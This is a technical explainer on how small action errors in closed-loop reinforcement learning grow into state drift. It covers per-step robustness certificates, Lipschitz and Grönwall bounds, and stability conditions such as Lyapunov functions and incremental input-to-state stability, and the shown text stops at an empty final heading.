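# How small action errors grow into large state drift in closed-loop reinforcement learning

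## How a small action error changes the states that follow

In reinforcement learning, an agent, such as the controller of a walking robot, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can over time. Each action changes the state from which the agent chooses the next one, so an error in one action can affect later steps. The agent may correct the error within a few steps, carry it along unchanged, or make it worse with every step until the robot falls. Which of these happens depends on how the agent and its surroundings interact, so knowing that each action is nearly right is not enough to predict the outcome.

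### States, actions and the closed loop

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, which Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, builds from a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule, a reward function and a discount factor. The state s describes everything about the situation that affects what happens next, such as a robot's joint angles and velocities. The action a is what the agent does at one step, such as applying a torque at each joint. The transition rule gives the probability of each possible next state s' for a given state and action, and the reward function returns one number per step. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count by giving a reward t steps ahead a weight of γ^t in the total. The agent's policy π is the rule it uses to choose an action from what it observes. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the expected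 total reward.

In many control problems, the current state s and action a fully determine the next state s'. The transition rule is then a function, s' = f(s, a), which engineers call the dynamics. Young and Pugeault (2024) use this form for simulated walking and balancing tasks in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. An episode is one run from a starting state to the end, and the horizon is the number of steps in it.

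In closed-loop operation, each action depends on the state that earlier actions produced. Given a policy π and dynamics f, the initial state determines the rest of the episode: s₁ = f(s₀, π(s₀)), s₂ = f(s₁, π(s₁)), and so on to the horizon. An agent that executes a fixed list of actions without observing the state runs in open loop. Closing the loop lets an agent notice when it is off course and correct itself, but it also means that a wrong action changes the input to the next decision.

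### Where action deviations come from

An action deviation is the difference at one step between the action the agent takes and the action the unperturbed policy would take in the same state. The meaning of "unperturbed" depends on the source of the error.

Much of the research on robustness concerns faulty observations. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) attributes these to sensor noise, uncertainty in the environment and outside interference. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car that plans its route from GPS coordinates. If the coordinates are slightly off, the car steers for the wrong position and may hit a wall. In the paper's model, an adversary replaces the true state s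 with a nearby state before the agent sees it. The agent acts on the false state, but the environment moves on from the true one, so the false observation can damage the trajectory only by changing the agent's action.

Action errors also remain after training. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) study agents that learn to copy an expert from recorded demonstrations, so error is measured against the expert's action. They distinguish the agent's error on the recorded states from its error when it acts on its own, which can be far larger.

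Compressing a policy can also cause small action errors. In *Quantizing in the Loop*, Chen, Chamadol and colleagues (2026) rounded the weights of vision-language-action models (large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements) from 16 bits to 2. Standard rounding methods keep the network accurate on a set of recorded demonstrations by pushing the unavoidable error into input directions that hardly occur there. Take a unit that computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. If x₂ is close to zero throughout the demonstrations, even a large error in w₂ barely changes the unit's output on them. But the rounded policy acts slightly differently from the original and reaches a state where x₂ is not zero, so the error in w₂ now affects the output. This moves the robot further from the states in the demonstrations, where the rounding error affects its actions even more.

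In one simulated episode run by Chen and colleagues, the original policy opened a drawer after 19 calls to the network. The version rounded to 2 bits started from the same state with the same random noise, but it diverged and had still not opened the drawer after 38 calls. The researchers also measured how far the network's inputs during use had shifted from those in the demonstrations. States that the rounded policy itself caused accounted for 45% of the shift in the language part of the network and up to 83% in some of the layers that produce the actions. Changes in lighting and camera geometry accounted for the rest.

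A motor may deliver slightly more or less torque than the policy commands. The tests in *CORE-RL* (2026) imitate such errors by adding bounded noise to the actions. They also add bounded noise to the states, and run 10,000 episodes for each combination of noise levels.

### Action deviation, state drift and value loss

An action deviation is a difference in the action at one step. State drift is the distance between the perturbed and unperturbed trajectories at a given step, so it includes the effect of every earlier deviation. Value loss is the drop in expected total reward that the perturbation causes. People often conflate these quantities, usually by assuming that small deviations mean small drift and that small drift means little lost reward.

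The size of a state drift does not reliably indicate how much value is lost. Young and Pugeault trained a policy to balance a pole on a cart, using Dreamer V3, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment. Two runs that began 0.0001 units apart followed clearly different paths, but the motion kept circling within a region of high reward, so the large drift caused little loss of value. A drift of only a few centimetres can cause a large loss if it sends a car into a wall.

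### What a per-step certificate proves

A per-step certificate is a proof that, at a given state, no allowed observation perturbation changes the action by more than a stated amount. "Allowed" usually means that the observation is off by at most some bound ε. Researchers obtain such proofs with methods such as tracing the whole set of possible observations through the network or averaging its outputs over random noise.

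What a proof can guarantee depends on whether the actions are discrete or continuous. When the agent picks from a finite list, as in most video games, a proof can show that the action stays exactly the same. *CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) defines the certificate at a state s as the largest perturbation size for which π(s + δ) = π(s) holds for every perturbation δ up to that size. Zhang and colleagues note that nobody can certify that the action stays the same when actions are continuous, such as torques. The certificate is instead a number U such that ‖π(ŝ) − π(s)‖ ≤ U for every allowed reading ŝ.

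Both versions compare two actions in the same state. This is the right comparison at the first step of an episode. From the second step on, the perturbed agent may be in a different state from the one it would have reached without the perturbation, and the certificate does not relate the actions it would take in those two states.

*Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation* (Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri, 2023) gives a simple example. Leaving out the random noise, the dynamics are s' = s + a, the policy is a = s, the reward at each step is s + a, and the observation may be off by up to 0.5. The episode starts at s = 1 and lasts two steps. Without observation error, the agent takes action 1, moves to state 2, takes action 2 and collects a total reward of 6. If every reading is 0.5 too low, the agent takes action 0.5 and moves to state 1.5, where it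 reads 1, takes action 1 and ends with a total reward of 4.

The action deviation is 0.5 at both steps, exactly as the certificate allows, because an undisturbed agent in state 1.5 would have taken action 1.5. But the second action differs by 1.0 from the second action of the unperturbed episode. Half of that difference comes from the displaced state, and the certificate covers only the other half, which comes from the new reading error.

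Yang and colleagues criticize most earlier certified methods for working step by step and giving no guarantee about accumulated effects. In robotics, *Factored Diffusion Policies* (2026) also makes this distinction in a comparison table that lists bounds on single-step action error separately from guarantees of task success.

### One action bound, three kinds of drift

How much the displaced state adds to the drift depends on the dynamics. Suppose the state is a single number s with dynamics s' = g·s + a, and the policy is a = −0.1·s, which pushes the state back towards zero. If the observation is off by at most 0.1, the action is off by at most 0.01 in every state. This bound on the action error is the certificate, and it depends on the policy but not on g.

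Write d for the signed difference between the perturbed and the unperturbed state; its size is the drift. Subtracting one trajectory from the other gives

d' = k·d + e, with k = g − 0.1 and |e| ≤ 0.01,

where e is the action deviation. Each step multiplies the old difference by k and then adds a new error. If both trajectories start together and the error is always 0.01 in the same direction, which is the worst case when k is positive, the drift after n steps is 0.01·(1 + k + k² + … + kⁿ⁻¹). Setting g to 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 gives the three rows below.

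| k | Largest action deviation | Drift after 10 steps | Drift after 50 steps | Drift after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.065 | 0.099 | just under 0.1 |
| 1.0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 11.6 | about 1,378 |

All three rows have the same policy and certificate but different values of k. With k = 0.9, each error shrinks by a tenth per step, so the drift stays below 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.1 however long the episode lasts. With k = 1, errors stay the same size, so a hundred errors of 0.01 add up to 1. With k = 1.1, an error doubles about every seven steps.

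These are worst cases, and errors that alternate in sign cause less drift. When k = 1, the drift from alternating errors never exceeds 0.01, but when k = 1.1 it still reaches about 66 by step 100. With k = 1.1, a single error of 0.01 at the first step grows to a drift of about 125 over the same period.

The example also shows that more drift does not always cause more value loss. If the episode starts at zero and each step with the state between −2 and 2 gives a reward of 1, the first two systems lose no reward, although one drifts ten times as far as the other. The third leaves the interval at step 32 and receives no reward from then on.

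The borderline case k = 1 arises wherever nothing pulls a system back along some direction. It also occurs inside networks that carry a memory from step to step. *What Can a Recurrent State Safely Forget?* (2026) describes how errors in these networks accumulate along such neutral directions unless fresh observations correct them.

In real systems, the factor k varies with state and direction, so general growth bounds use a Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can stretch the distance between two inputs. Physical limits stop the drift from growing forever. The error e may also grow, as it does in the rounded robot policies, where it is larger in states missing from the demonstrations.

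### When no action changes

Per-step certificates guarantee zero state drift and an unchanged total reward over the whole episode if the actions are discrete, the dynamics are deterministic, and every visited state has a certificate that the action stays exactly the same. The perturbed agent then takes the same first action as the unperturbed one, so it reaches the same next state. The certificate for that state guarantees that the next action is also the same, and this continues until the horizon.

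Wu and colleagues reduce this condition to one number. They compute the certified perturbation size at each step, and if the actual perturbation stays below the smallest of these values, the episode's return does not change. In the video game Pong, the certified size rises and falls periodically during play, and its lowest value sets the limit for the whole episode, even if the average is high. Zhang and colleagues trained Pong agents for which every action in the test episodes had a certificate, so they could guarantee the score from those starting conditions. They could not extend the guarantee to all starting conditions because there are too many to enumerate.

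A single uncertified state is enough to invalidate the argument. If a false reading can switch the action there from "up" to "down", the episode branches, and the certificates collected along the original trajectory may not cover the states on the new branch. The switch is also a large action deviation, even if the reading error is small. Zhang and colleagues calculate that an exhaustive check has to run mⁿ trajectories for n uncertified states with m possible actions at each (their appendix prints the letters the other way round). Twenty such states with two actions each require more than a million trajectories.

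With continuous actions, the argument fails at the first step. The certificate allows the action to change by up to U, and any nonzero change generally shifts the next state. How far the trajectories then separate depends on k, or its equivalent in a real system, and the certificate contains no information about that.

### The kinds of evidence

A proof holds for every allowed perturbation if its assumptions about the dynamics are true. These assumptions are often hard to check for a learned policy in an unfamiliar environment. Some proofs bound the state drift, and others directly bound the lost reward, as Li and colleagues do for perturbations that share a fixed budget over the episode. A few proofs show that no method of a certain type can avoid rapid error growth.

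Experiments on trained policies need no such assumptions, since the simulator or the robot supplies the dynamics. But their results cover only the perturbations tested, and a policy that withstands one attack may fail under a more effective one.

For the largest robot policies, the evidence consists mostly of success rates. Researchers compare these with an offline score, which measures how closely the policy's predicted actions match recorded data without executing them. This comparison directly tests whether per-step accuracy predicts the outcome, and it can fail to. *LoopQ* (2026) reports the same success rate for rounding methods whose action errors differ about twentyfold. However, a success rate alone does not show whether the drift stayed small or the policy completed the task despite it.

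## Worst-case drift bounds from Lipschitz constants

The growth factor k of a real system is seldom known exactly, so researchers replace it with an upper bound computed from Lipschitz constants. The resulting drift bound holds for every sequence of action errors within the stated limit. But it can be several hundred times larger than the true drift, mainly because a Lipschitz constant is the same whether the policy pushes the state back or further away.

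### From one step to many

Cao, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SegDiff*, write out the standard derivation for a robot policy that imitates an expert. The same steps work for any perturbed policy. They need three assumptions:

- The dynamics have constants L_s for the state and L_a for the action: ‖f(ŝ, â) − f(s, a)‖ ≤ L_s·‖ŝ − s‖ + L_a·‖â − a‖.
- The policy has a constant L_π: ‖π(ŝ) − π(s)‖ ≤ L_π·‖ŝ − s‖.
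- In every state ŝ that the perturbed agent visits, its action â differs from π(ŝ) by at most ε.

Write d = ‖ŝ − s‖ for the drift at one step and d' for the drift at the next, so that

d' = ‖f(ŝ, â) − f(s, π(s))‖.

Now add and subtract f(ŝ, π(ŝ)), the state that would follow from ŝ if the agent made no error there. The triangle inequality gives

d' ≤ ‖f(ŝ, â) − f(ŝ, π(ŝ))‖ + ‖f(ŝ, π(ŝ)) − f(s, π(s))‖.

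The left-hand term compares two actions in the same state, so it is at most L_a·ε. The right-hand term compares two states in which the policy acts without error. It is at most L_s·d for the difference in state, plus L_a·L_π·d for the difference in action that the displaced state causes. Together,

d' ≤ K·d + L_a·ε, with K = L_s + L_a·L_π.

If both trajectories start in the same state, the drift is at most L_a·ε after one step, L_a·ε·(1 + K) after two, and after n steps

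d ≤ L_a·ε·(1 + K + K² + … + Kⁿ⁻¹).

For K different from 1, the sum in brackets equals (Kⁿ − 1)/(K − 1). The bound behaves in the same three ways as it does for k. If K is below 1, it levels off at L_a·ε/(1 − K). If K equals 1, it grows linearly, as n·L_a·ε. If K is above 1, it grows exponentially, and a more accurate policy delays that growth only a little. Cutting ε tenfold means the bound reaches a given size about log 10/log K steps later, which is 24 steps for K = 1.1 and fewer than six for K = 1.5.

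### Grönwall's inequality and continuous time

Physical systems move continuously, so their dynamics give a rate of change, ds/dt = F(s, a). If L_s and L_a are now the Lipschitz constants of F, the same adding and subtracting gives

dd/dt ≤ β·d + L_a·ε, with β = L_s + L_a·L_π.

This limits how fast the drift can grow. A lemma that Thomas Grönwall published in 1919 turns it into a limit on the drift itself. In the form needed here, it says that if a function u satisfies du/dt ≤ β·u + b(t) for a constant β, then

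u(t) ≤ e^(βt)·u(0) + ∫₀ᵗ e^(β(t−τ))·b(τ) dτ.

The proof multiplies u by e^(−βt). By the product rule, the derivative of e^(−βt)·u is e^(−βt)·(du/dt − β·u), which is at most e^(−βt)·b(t). Integrating from 0 to t gives

e^(−βt)·u(t) − u(0) ≤ ∫₀ᵗ e^(−βτ)·b(τ) dτ,

and multiplying through by e^(βt), which is positive, gives the result.

For the drift, u(0) is zero and b is the constant L_a·ε, so

d(t) ≤ (L_a·ε/β)·(e^(βt) − 1).

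This is the limit of the step-by-step bound as the step length h goes to zero. Each step has K = 1 + β·h, and over t/h steps these factors multiply to (1 + β·h)^(t/h), which is roughly e^(βt) when h is small.

The continuous version lacks the case where the bound levels off, because β is a sum of nonnegative numbers. For example, the system ds/dt = −s has no actions, and the distance between any two of its trajectories shrinks as e^(−t). But F has Lipschitz constant 1, so the bound allows the distance to grow as e^t. Grönwall's inequality also holds for negative β, but a negative rate has to come from the stability conditions in the next section.

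### Replayed actions and reacting policies

If an agent replays a fixed list of actions, the two trajectories receive the same action at each step, apart from the error, so the policy's constant L_π drops out and the recursion becomes d' ≤ L_s·d + L_a·ε. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) uses this open-loop form to bound how far an agent's path moves when its planner changes the control sequence. It then uses a second sum of the same kind to bound how far other agents move in response.

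For a policy that reacts to the state, the relevant factor is the Lipschitz constant of the composed map s ↦ f(s, π(s)). K is an upper bound on this constant, which can be smaller than L_s if the policy corrects displacements or larger if the policy amplifies them.

A controller that uses feedback does not always call for the closed-loop factor. Liu, Ma and Chen (2025), in *Model Predictive Control with High-Probability Safety Guarantee for Nonlinear Stochastic Systems*, study a controller that plans afresh at every step from the real, noisy state X. It applies the chosen action u(X) both to the real system and to a noise-free model x that runs alongside. For linear dynamics with noise w,

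X' = A·X + B·u(X) + w and x' = A·x + B·u(X).

Subtracting the model's state x from the real state X cancels the control term, so the gap between them evolves as A·(X − x) + w. The gap's growth therefore depends on the open-loop constant, which earlier work on the method had left unclear. But the model receives the real system's actions, whereas state drift compares the real run with an undisturbed run in which the policy chooses its own actions. State drift therefore still depends on the closed loop.

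Castellano, Pan and Mallada (2025), in *Data-driven Acceleration of MPC with Guarantees*, also need only the open-loop constant L_s. They compute good actions for many states in advance, and their policy reuses these stored actions in nearby states. If a stored action takes the system from its original state to a point at least a distance m inside the permitted region, the same action is safe for one step from any permitted state within m/L_s of the original. Their guarantee on total cost requires the discount factor times L_s to be below 1, so that discounting shrinks later costs faster than the trajectories from the two states can separate.

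### How the bound loses the sign of the feedback

For the dynamics s' = 1.2·s + a with the policy a = −0.3·s and action deviations of at most 0.01, the separate constants are L_s = 1.2, L_a = 1 and L_π = 0.3, so K = 1.5. Substituting the policy into the dynamics gives s' = 0.9·s, so the true factor is 0.9.

| Calculation | Factor | Largest drift after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed actions | 1.2 | 1.87 |
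| Reacting policy, composed map | 0.9 | 0.088 |
| Reacting policy, separate constants | 1.5 | 66.5 (upper bound only) |

Feedback cuts the drift to about a twentieth of what replaying the actions open-loop would give, but the bound computed from the separate Lipschitz constants is 35 times larger than the open-loop drift. The policy subtracts 0.3·s, but its Lipschitz constant gives only the size of that response, so the calculation adds 0.3 to 1.2 instead of subtracting it.

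A stronger correction widens the gap between the bound and the actual drift. With a = −0.5·s, the largest drift after 20 steps falls to 0.033, while the bound rises to about 581. The bound is therefore least informative for policies that correct errors strongly, which training often aims to produce.

The bound is still the tightest that these three constants allow. If the policy is instead a = +0.3·s and every action error is +0.01, the drift follows d' = 1.5·d + 0.01 and reaches exactly the 66.5 that the formula gives. This policy has the same Lipschitz constant as the original, so any bound that uses only L_s, L_a and L_π must hold for both. A smaller bound requires information about how the policy and the dynamics interact.

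The recursion gives only upper bounds, and a policy with a larger bound can drift less, as the reacting policy does in the table above. Cao and colleagues overlook this when they use the recursion to argue for their method, SegDiff, which predicts the whole path to the next "keypose", a moment when the gripper opens or closes or the arm almost stops. They argue that SegDiff must diverge more slowly than ordinary policies because its prediction errors within such a segment grow with L_s, while those of ordinary policies grow with K, which is larger.

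The derivation has other gaps. It takes the predicted actions to lie within ε of the expert's actions along the expert's path, but its assumption only compares actions in the same state. It also compares a total with a maximum. For ordinary policies with K = 1, it sums the drift over all T steps, which gives order T². For SegDiff, it takes the largest single error, which is of order S, the length of the longest segment. The largest single drift of an ordinary policy is of order T, so the two should be compared as T against S, and even that assumes the error returns to almost zero at each keypose.

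SegDiff succeeds in 86.7% of attempts on ten simulated tasks, compared with 54.4% for Diffusion Policy, the fixed-length method from which it takes most of its settings. These success rates do not show that slower error growth explains the difference.

Calculations with sets of states can lose the sign in the same way. Suppose s lies between −1 and 1 in the example above. Adding the range of 1.2·s to the range of −0.3·s gives −1.5 to 1.5, but combining the two terms first gives −0.9 to 0.9. The interaction-based method in *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* (2023) adds linear bounds on the neural network controller to the dynamics before it separates positive from negative influences, so opposing effects can cancel.

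### Tighter versions of the recursion

*Generalizable Optimal Control with Transformers* (2026) keeps the sign by working with the composed system throughout. For linear dynamics, the difference z between the two trajectories follows z' = A_cl·z + B·e, where the matrix A_cl already includes the feedback and e is the action error. The proof measures drift by a weighted square, Ω = zᵀPz, with P chosen so that Ω falls by exactly ‖z‖² per step when there is no error. With bounded errors, Ω' ≤ (1 − q)·Ω + c for some q between 0 and 1, so Ω never exceeds c/q. In the example with factor 0.9, this method bounds the drift at about 0.1, almost exactly the true long-run limit.

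The weighting matters when the state has several components, because the composed map can increase the Euclidean distance between two states even in a stable system. For example, in the system s₁' = 0.9·s₁ + s₂ and s₂' = 0.9·s₂, the difference between any two states eventually shrinks toward zero, but a single step can multiply their distance by 1.53, so the basic recursion gives an exponentially growing bound. If each unit of s₂ counts as 20 units of distance, the factor drops below 0.95 and the bound levels off.

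*Act on the Low Frequencies* (2026) applies the composed factor to robot policies that plan actions in chunks, meaning several at a time. It compares a policy that executes truncated chunks with a reference policy. Let ζ be the difference between the two chunks in the same state, L the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics with respect to the chunk, and ρ < 1 the factor by which the reference loop shrinks distances. The drift at time t is then at most

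L·(ζ_{t−1} + ρ·ζ_{t−2} + ρ²·ζ_{t−3} + …),

which never exceeds L·ζ_max/(1 − ρ). An error counts for less the longer ago it happened, so a few poor chunks early on do little lasting harm. The result does assume a region that contains both trajectories and on which the factor ρ holds. Someone applying it to a real robot would have to establish that separately.

A single global constant must also hold at the worst place in the state space, even if the agent seldom goes there. *Dynamics of Protected State Evolution* (2026) uses a separate constant L_k for each step, valid only inside a ball around the planned state. The radius of the next ball is L_k times the current radius plus the new one-step error. If the true state is inside the current ball, L_k applies and the next state is inside the next ball. A true state that starts inside the first ball therefore stays inside every later ball up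 to the horizon. Suppose L_k is 0.9 for 18 of 20 steps and 1.5 for the other two. The bound on an initial displacement then shrinks to about a third of its original size, whereas using 1.5 for every step would make it grow more than 3,000-fold.

### Ceilings and typical drift

A small worst-case bound is strong evidence that drift will stay small, since no allowed sequence of errors can push the drift above it. When the bound is large, the true drift may be large or tiny. Even where the bound is exact, random errors seldom produce that much drift.

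Liu and colleagues bound how far a system strays under random noise with mean zero. The bound holds for the entire trajectory at once, with a chosen probability such as 99.99%. When the Lipschitz constant is 1, it grows with the square root of the horizon, whereas the worst case grows in proportion to the horizon. Choosing a higher probability increases the bound only slightly, since it depends on the permitted failure probability δ only through the square root of log(1/δ).

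Suppose each action error in the three systems from the first section is +0.01 or −0.01 with equal probability, independently of the others. After 100 steps, the typical (root-mean-square) drift compares with the worst case as follows.

| Factor k | Typical drift | Worst-case drift |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.023 | 0.1 |
| 1.0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | about 301 | about 1,378 |

Random signs reduce the drift in every row, but they do not stop exponential growth. A trained network's errors also may not be random. If the network always steers slightly too far left, its errors add up much as in the worst case, and an adversary can choose errors that add up this way.

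### Supervising how the action changes

The recursion assumes that the action error stays below ε in every state the perturbed agent visits. This is doubtful for a policy trained on recordings, because its errors tend to grow in unfamiliar states, as they did in the robot policies rounded to 2 bits. In *Higher-Order Action Supervision Makes A Strong Policy Class* (October 2026), Cheng, Hou and colleagues prove a bound that uses the action error only along the expert's own trajectory.

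Their training method asks the policy to match both the expert's action and the rate at which that action changes. By the chain rule, the policy's action changes at the rate ∇π(s)·ṡ, where ṡ is the rate of change of the state. For a policy that outputs a single action, the training loss is

‖π(s) − a‖² + ‖∇π(s)·ṡ − ȧ‖²,

where the differences between consecutive recorded states and actions stand in for ṡ and ȧ.

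Write π* for the expert's policy, s*(t) for its trajectory and e(s) = π(s) − π*(s) for the policy error. Theorem 1 says that

‖e(s*(t))‖ ≤ ‖e(s*(0))‖ + t·M,

where M is the largest mismatch up to time t between the two rates of change along the expert's trajectory. The proof integrates the derivative of the error. Theorem 2 bounds the drift between the learned policy's trajectory and the expert's:

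d(t) ≤ (L_a/β)·(e^(βt) − 1)·max ‖e(s*(τ))‖, with β = L_s + L_a·L_π* + L_a·L_e.

The new constant L_e limits how fast the policy error changes along the straight line between the two trajectories. The policy error at the agent's state is therefore at most the error at the expert's state plus L_e·d. Substituting this bound into the continuous recursion and applying Grönwall's inequality gives the theorem.

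Matching the rates more closely lowers the limit on e, and therefore the multiplier in front of the exponential, but does not necessarily lower β. The extra loss constrains the policy's response only along the expert's direction of motion, while L_e has to cover displacements in any direction, including sideways off the path. Since β cannot be negative, the bound still grows exponentially unless the error on the expert's trajectory is zero.

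Cheng and colleagues added their method to four existing algorithms for offline reinforcement learning, which trains an agent on recorded data without letting it act. They used 50 navigation and manipulation tasks from the benchmark OGBench and 12 walking and running tasks from D4RL, cutting the D4RL data to 10,000 steps per task. The table gives average scores over five training runs.

| Algorithm | OGBench, original | OGBench, with the method | D4RL, original | D4RL, with the method |
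|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC | 35 | 41 | 13.6 | 39.9 |
| ReBRAC | 31 | 44 | 21.8 | 41.5 |
| IQL | 23 | 30 | 31.4 | 42.6 |
| IFQL | 30 | 43 | 44.0 | 51.6 |

IFQL's score rose from 0 to 88 on one OGBench manipulation task. On the reduced D4RL data, the largest gain was from 2.7 to 82.3, for TD3+BC on a two-legged walker with expert recordings. Most of the benefit disappears with the full D4RL datasets, where TD3+BC's average rises only from 78.6 to 80.2. These experiments also changed how the algorithms estimate future reward, so the gains do not come from the action term alone.

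Plain imitation isolates that term and is also the setting of the theorems. With 10,000 steps of expert data and a policy that outputs a single action, the walker's score rose from 26.7 to 91.1 and the one-legged hopper's from 21.5 to 67.3. The half-cheetah, a simulated running animal, improved only from 2.4 to 5.7.

Lowering the policy's Lipschitz constant directly would tighten the bound from the basic recursion, but it worked less well than the method of Cheng and colleagues. On nine of the small-data tasks, TD3+BC averaged 14.7 both on its own and with LipsNet, a network design that limits the Lipschitz constant, and 45.8 with their method. They attribute LipsNet's result to a loss of flexibility, which makes it hard for the network to fit a small dataset. A policy that responds less to the state has a smaller K, but it may also imitate the expert less accurately or correct its own displacements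 too weakly.

In the recorded test runs, the new policies change their actions less from one step to the next. Cheng and colleagues did not measure state drift or estimate the constants in Theorem 2, so the higher scores could come from smaller errors on familiar states, better recovery from unfamiliar ones, or both.

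## Stability conditions that keep drift bounded

Each stability condition requires a measure of distance that shrinks whenever the policy acts without error. Such a measure gives a limit on the drift that does not depend on episode length. Stability conditions account for whether the policy's response increases or reduces drift, whereas a bound built from separate Lipschitz constants is derived as if every response increased it.

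### Lyapunov functions

In 1892 the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov published a way to prove that a system settles down, which doesn't require solving its equations of motion. The method needs a function V that is zero at the resting state, positive everywhere else, and decreasing along every trajectory. For a pendulum with friction, V is the energy, which friction reduces until the pendulum hangs still.

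If V falls by a fixed fraction per step, it also limits the effect of action errors. Suppose that V scales like a distance, that a step without error multiplies it by at most ρ < 1, and that an action error of size ε adds at most cε. Then

V' ≤ ρ·V + cε,

and the same summation as for the Lipschitz bound gives, after n steps,

Vₙ ≤ ρⁿ·V₀ + cε·(1 − ρⁿ)/(1 − ρ).

The first term decays to zero and the second never exceeds cε/(1 − ρ), so V settles at or below that level. If V starts below that level, it stays below it.

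Unlike K, the factor ρ describes the dynamics and the policy together, so a policy that corrects errors lowers it. We can also choose V. For example, the weighted square Ω in the previous section was a Lyapunov function for the difference between two trajectories, and its square root scales like a distance. A bound on V also bounds the distance only if V is at least m times the distance for some m > 0. The distance then settles at or below cε/(m·(1 − ρ)). If V rises slowly in some direction, m is small and the state can move far in that direction.

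### Input-to-state stability

A system can settle perfectly when left alone and still react badly to small, persistent errors. Input-to-state stability rules this out. As Sontag explains in *Input to State Stability and Related Notions*, a system has this property if every trajectory satisfies

‖s(t)‖ ≤ β(‖s₀‖, t) + γ(max ‖e‖),

where e is an outside input, here the action deviation. The function β gives the remaining effect of the starting state and falls to zero over time. The function γ, called the gain, is zero for zero input and increases with the size of the input. For linear systems γ is a constant times max ‖e‖, but for nonlinear systems it may curve steeply.

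One of Sontag's examples, ds/dt = −arctan(s) + e, shows why. The pull back to zero never exceeds π/2, or about 1.57. A constant push of e = 0.01 moves the state to about 0.01, a push of 1 moves it to 1.56, and a push of 1.5 moves it to 14.1. With a push of 1.6 the state grows without bound, so the system is not input-to-state stable, although it returns to zero from any state once the push ends.

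The same thing can happen in a robot arm. Sontag describes one that rotates while its hand slides along it, with a standard controller that pushes each joint towards a target position and damps its velocity. The arm reaches any fixed target, but some bounded, moving targets set off a resonance in which the state grows without limit. In the equations, a moving target acts exactly like an extra torque and force, so bounded action errors can set off the same resonance. The arm satisfies a weaker condition, integral input-to-state stability, which bounds the state by the accumulated effect of the errors. This keeps drift bounded after a short burst of errors, but the bound keeps rising if the errors never stop.

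Lyapunov functions remain the main tool for proving these properties. Sontag and Yuan Wang proved in 1995 that a system is input-to-state stable exactly when it has a function V with dV/dt ≤ −α(‖s‖) + γ(‖e‖), where α is zero at zero and increases without limit. A chain of input-to-state stable systems is also input-to-state stable. For example, a filter can estimate a robot's velocity and pass the estimate to a control loop, and the combined system is input-to-state stable if both parts are. If the control loop also affects the filter, the proof needs a further condition, roughly that an error shrinks each time it passes through both systems.

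### Comparing two trajectories

Drift is the distance between two trajectories, but input-to-state stability bounds each trajectory's distance from a resting state. Adding the bounds for the two trajectories gives a drift of at most 2·β(‖s₀‖, t) + γ(ε). The first term does not depend on ε, so the bound is large early in an episode even if the action errors are tiny.

The control theorist David Angeli set out the version needed for drift in 2002. *A Small-Gain Theorem with Applications to Input/Output Systems, Incremental Stability, Detectability* gives his definition of incremental input-to-state stability as a bound for any two trajectories of one system:

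‖s(t) − ŝ(t)‖ ≤ β(‖s₀ − ŝ₀‖, t) + γ(max ‖e − ê‖).

If both trajectories start in the same state, the β term is zero, so when one has no action errors and the other has errors of at most ε, the drift is at most γ(ε) at every step.

Rüffer, van de Wouw and Mueller (2013), in *Convergent systems vs. incremental stability*, constructed a system that shows how much the two-trajectory condition adds. All its trajectories spiral in towards the same bounded solution, and those farther out rotate faster. By the paper's formulas, two trajectories that start about 100 units out and 0.05 apart are 121 units apart after half a unit of time, because the outer one has gained half a turn on the other.

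In another of their examples, the state moves towards zero at a constant speed of 1 until it comes within 1 of zero, and then slows down. Two trajectories on the same side of zero stay the same distance apart until one of them gets that close. If both start at 101 and one has a constant speed error of 0.01, the drift grows to 1 over 100 units of time, as in the borderline case k = 1, although the system always returns to zero.

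Rüffer and colleagues prove that convergence to one solution and incremental stability are equivalent within a closed, bounded region that no trajectory leaves. But β can still be very large. In a region that contains the two spiralling trajectories, it must allow a separation of 0.05 to grow to 121. Rüffer and colleagues also show that a system is incrementally stable exactly when it has a Lyapunov function of two states, W(s, ŝ), that lies between two increasing functions of the distance between them and decreases along every pair of trajectories.

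Incremental stability makes trajectories converge toward each other, but not necessarily toward a useful state. In the system ds/dt = t − s, the distance between any two trajectories shrinks as e^(−t) while both grow without bound. A controller that always steers a robot into the same wall can also satisfy the condition.

### From a per-step certificate to a drift limit

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, use an exponential version of the definition, with constants C ≥ 1 and ρ < 1. For two trajectories that start together, it bounds the drift at step t by

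C·(δ_{t−1} + ρ·δ_{t−2} + ρ²·δ_{t−3} + …),

where δ is the difference in input at each step. They apply it to the closed loop s' = f(s, π(s) + e), in which the input e is exactly the action deviation. If no deviation exceeds ε, the drift never exceeds C·ε/(1 − ρ).

A per-step certificate does not by itself bound drift over many steps. If a certificate with bound U holds in every state the perturbed agent visits, and the loop with the unperturbed policy satisfies the definition above, the drift stays below C·U/(1 − ρ). For the system in the first section, with k = 0.9 and U = 0.01, C is 1 and ρ is 0.9, so the bound is 0.1, which equals the system's long-run limit.

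The stability condition must hold for the reference loop. When a learned policy copies an expert, the expert's loop is the reference, and it can be stable even if the learned policy's errors grow with distance from the expert's path. In that case no fixed ε bounds the errors, and the learned policy's loop can be unstable even though the expert's is stable, as Simchowitz and colleagues prove for a class of smooth policies.

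Some robots already have part of the stability they need. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues point out that many learned policies output a desired position, and a fast conventional controller moves the arm there. The system that the policy commands is then incrementally stable on its own, so a slightly wrong position command moves the arm to a slightly wrong position. The whole loop can still amplify this displacement, because the policy chooses its next command from the displaced state.

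### A growth rate that can be negative

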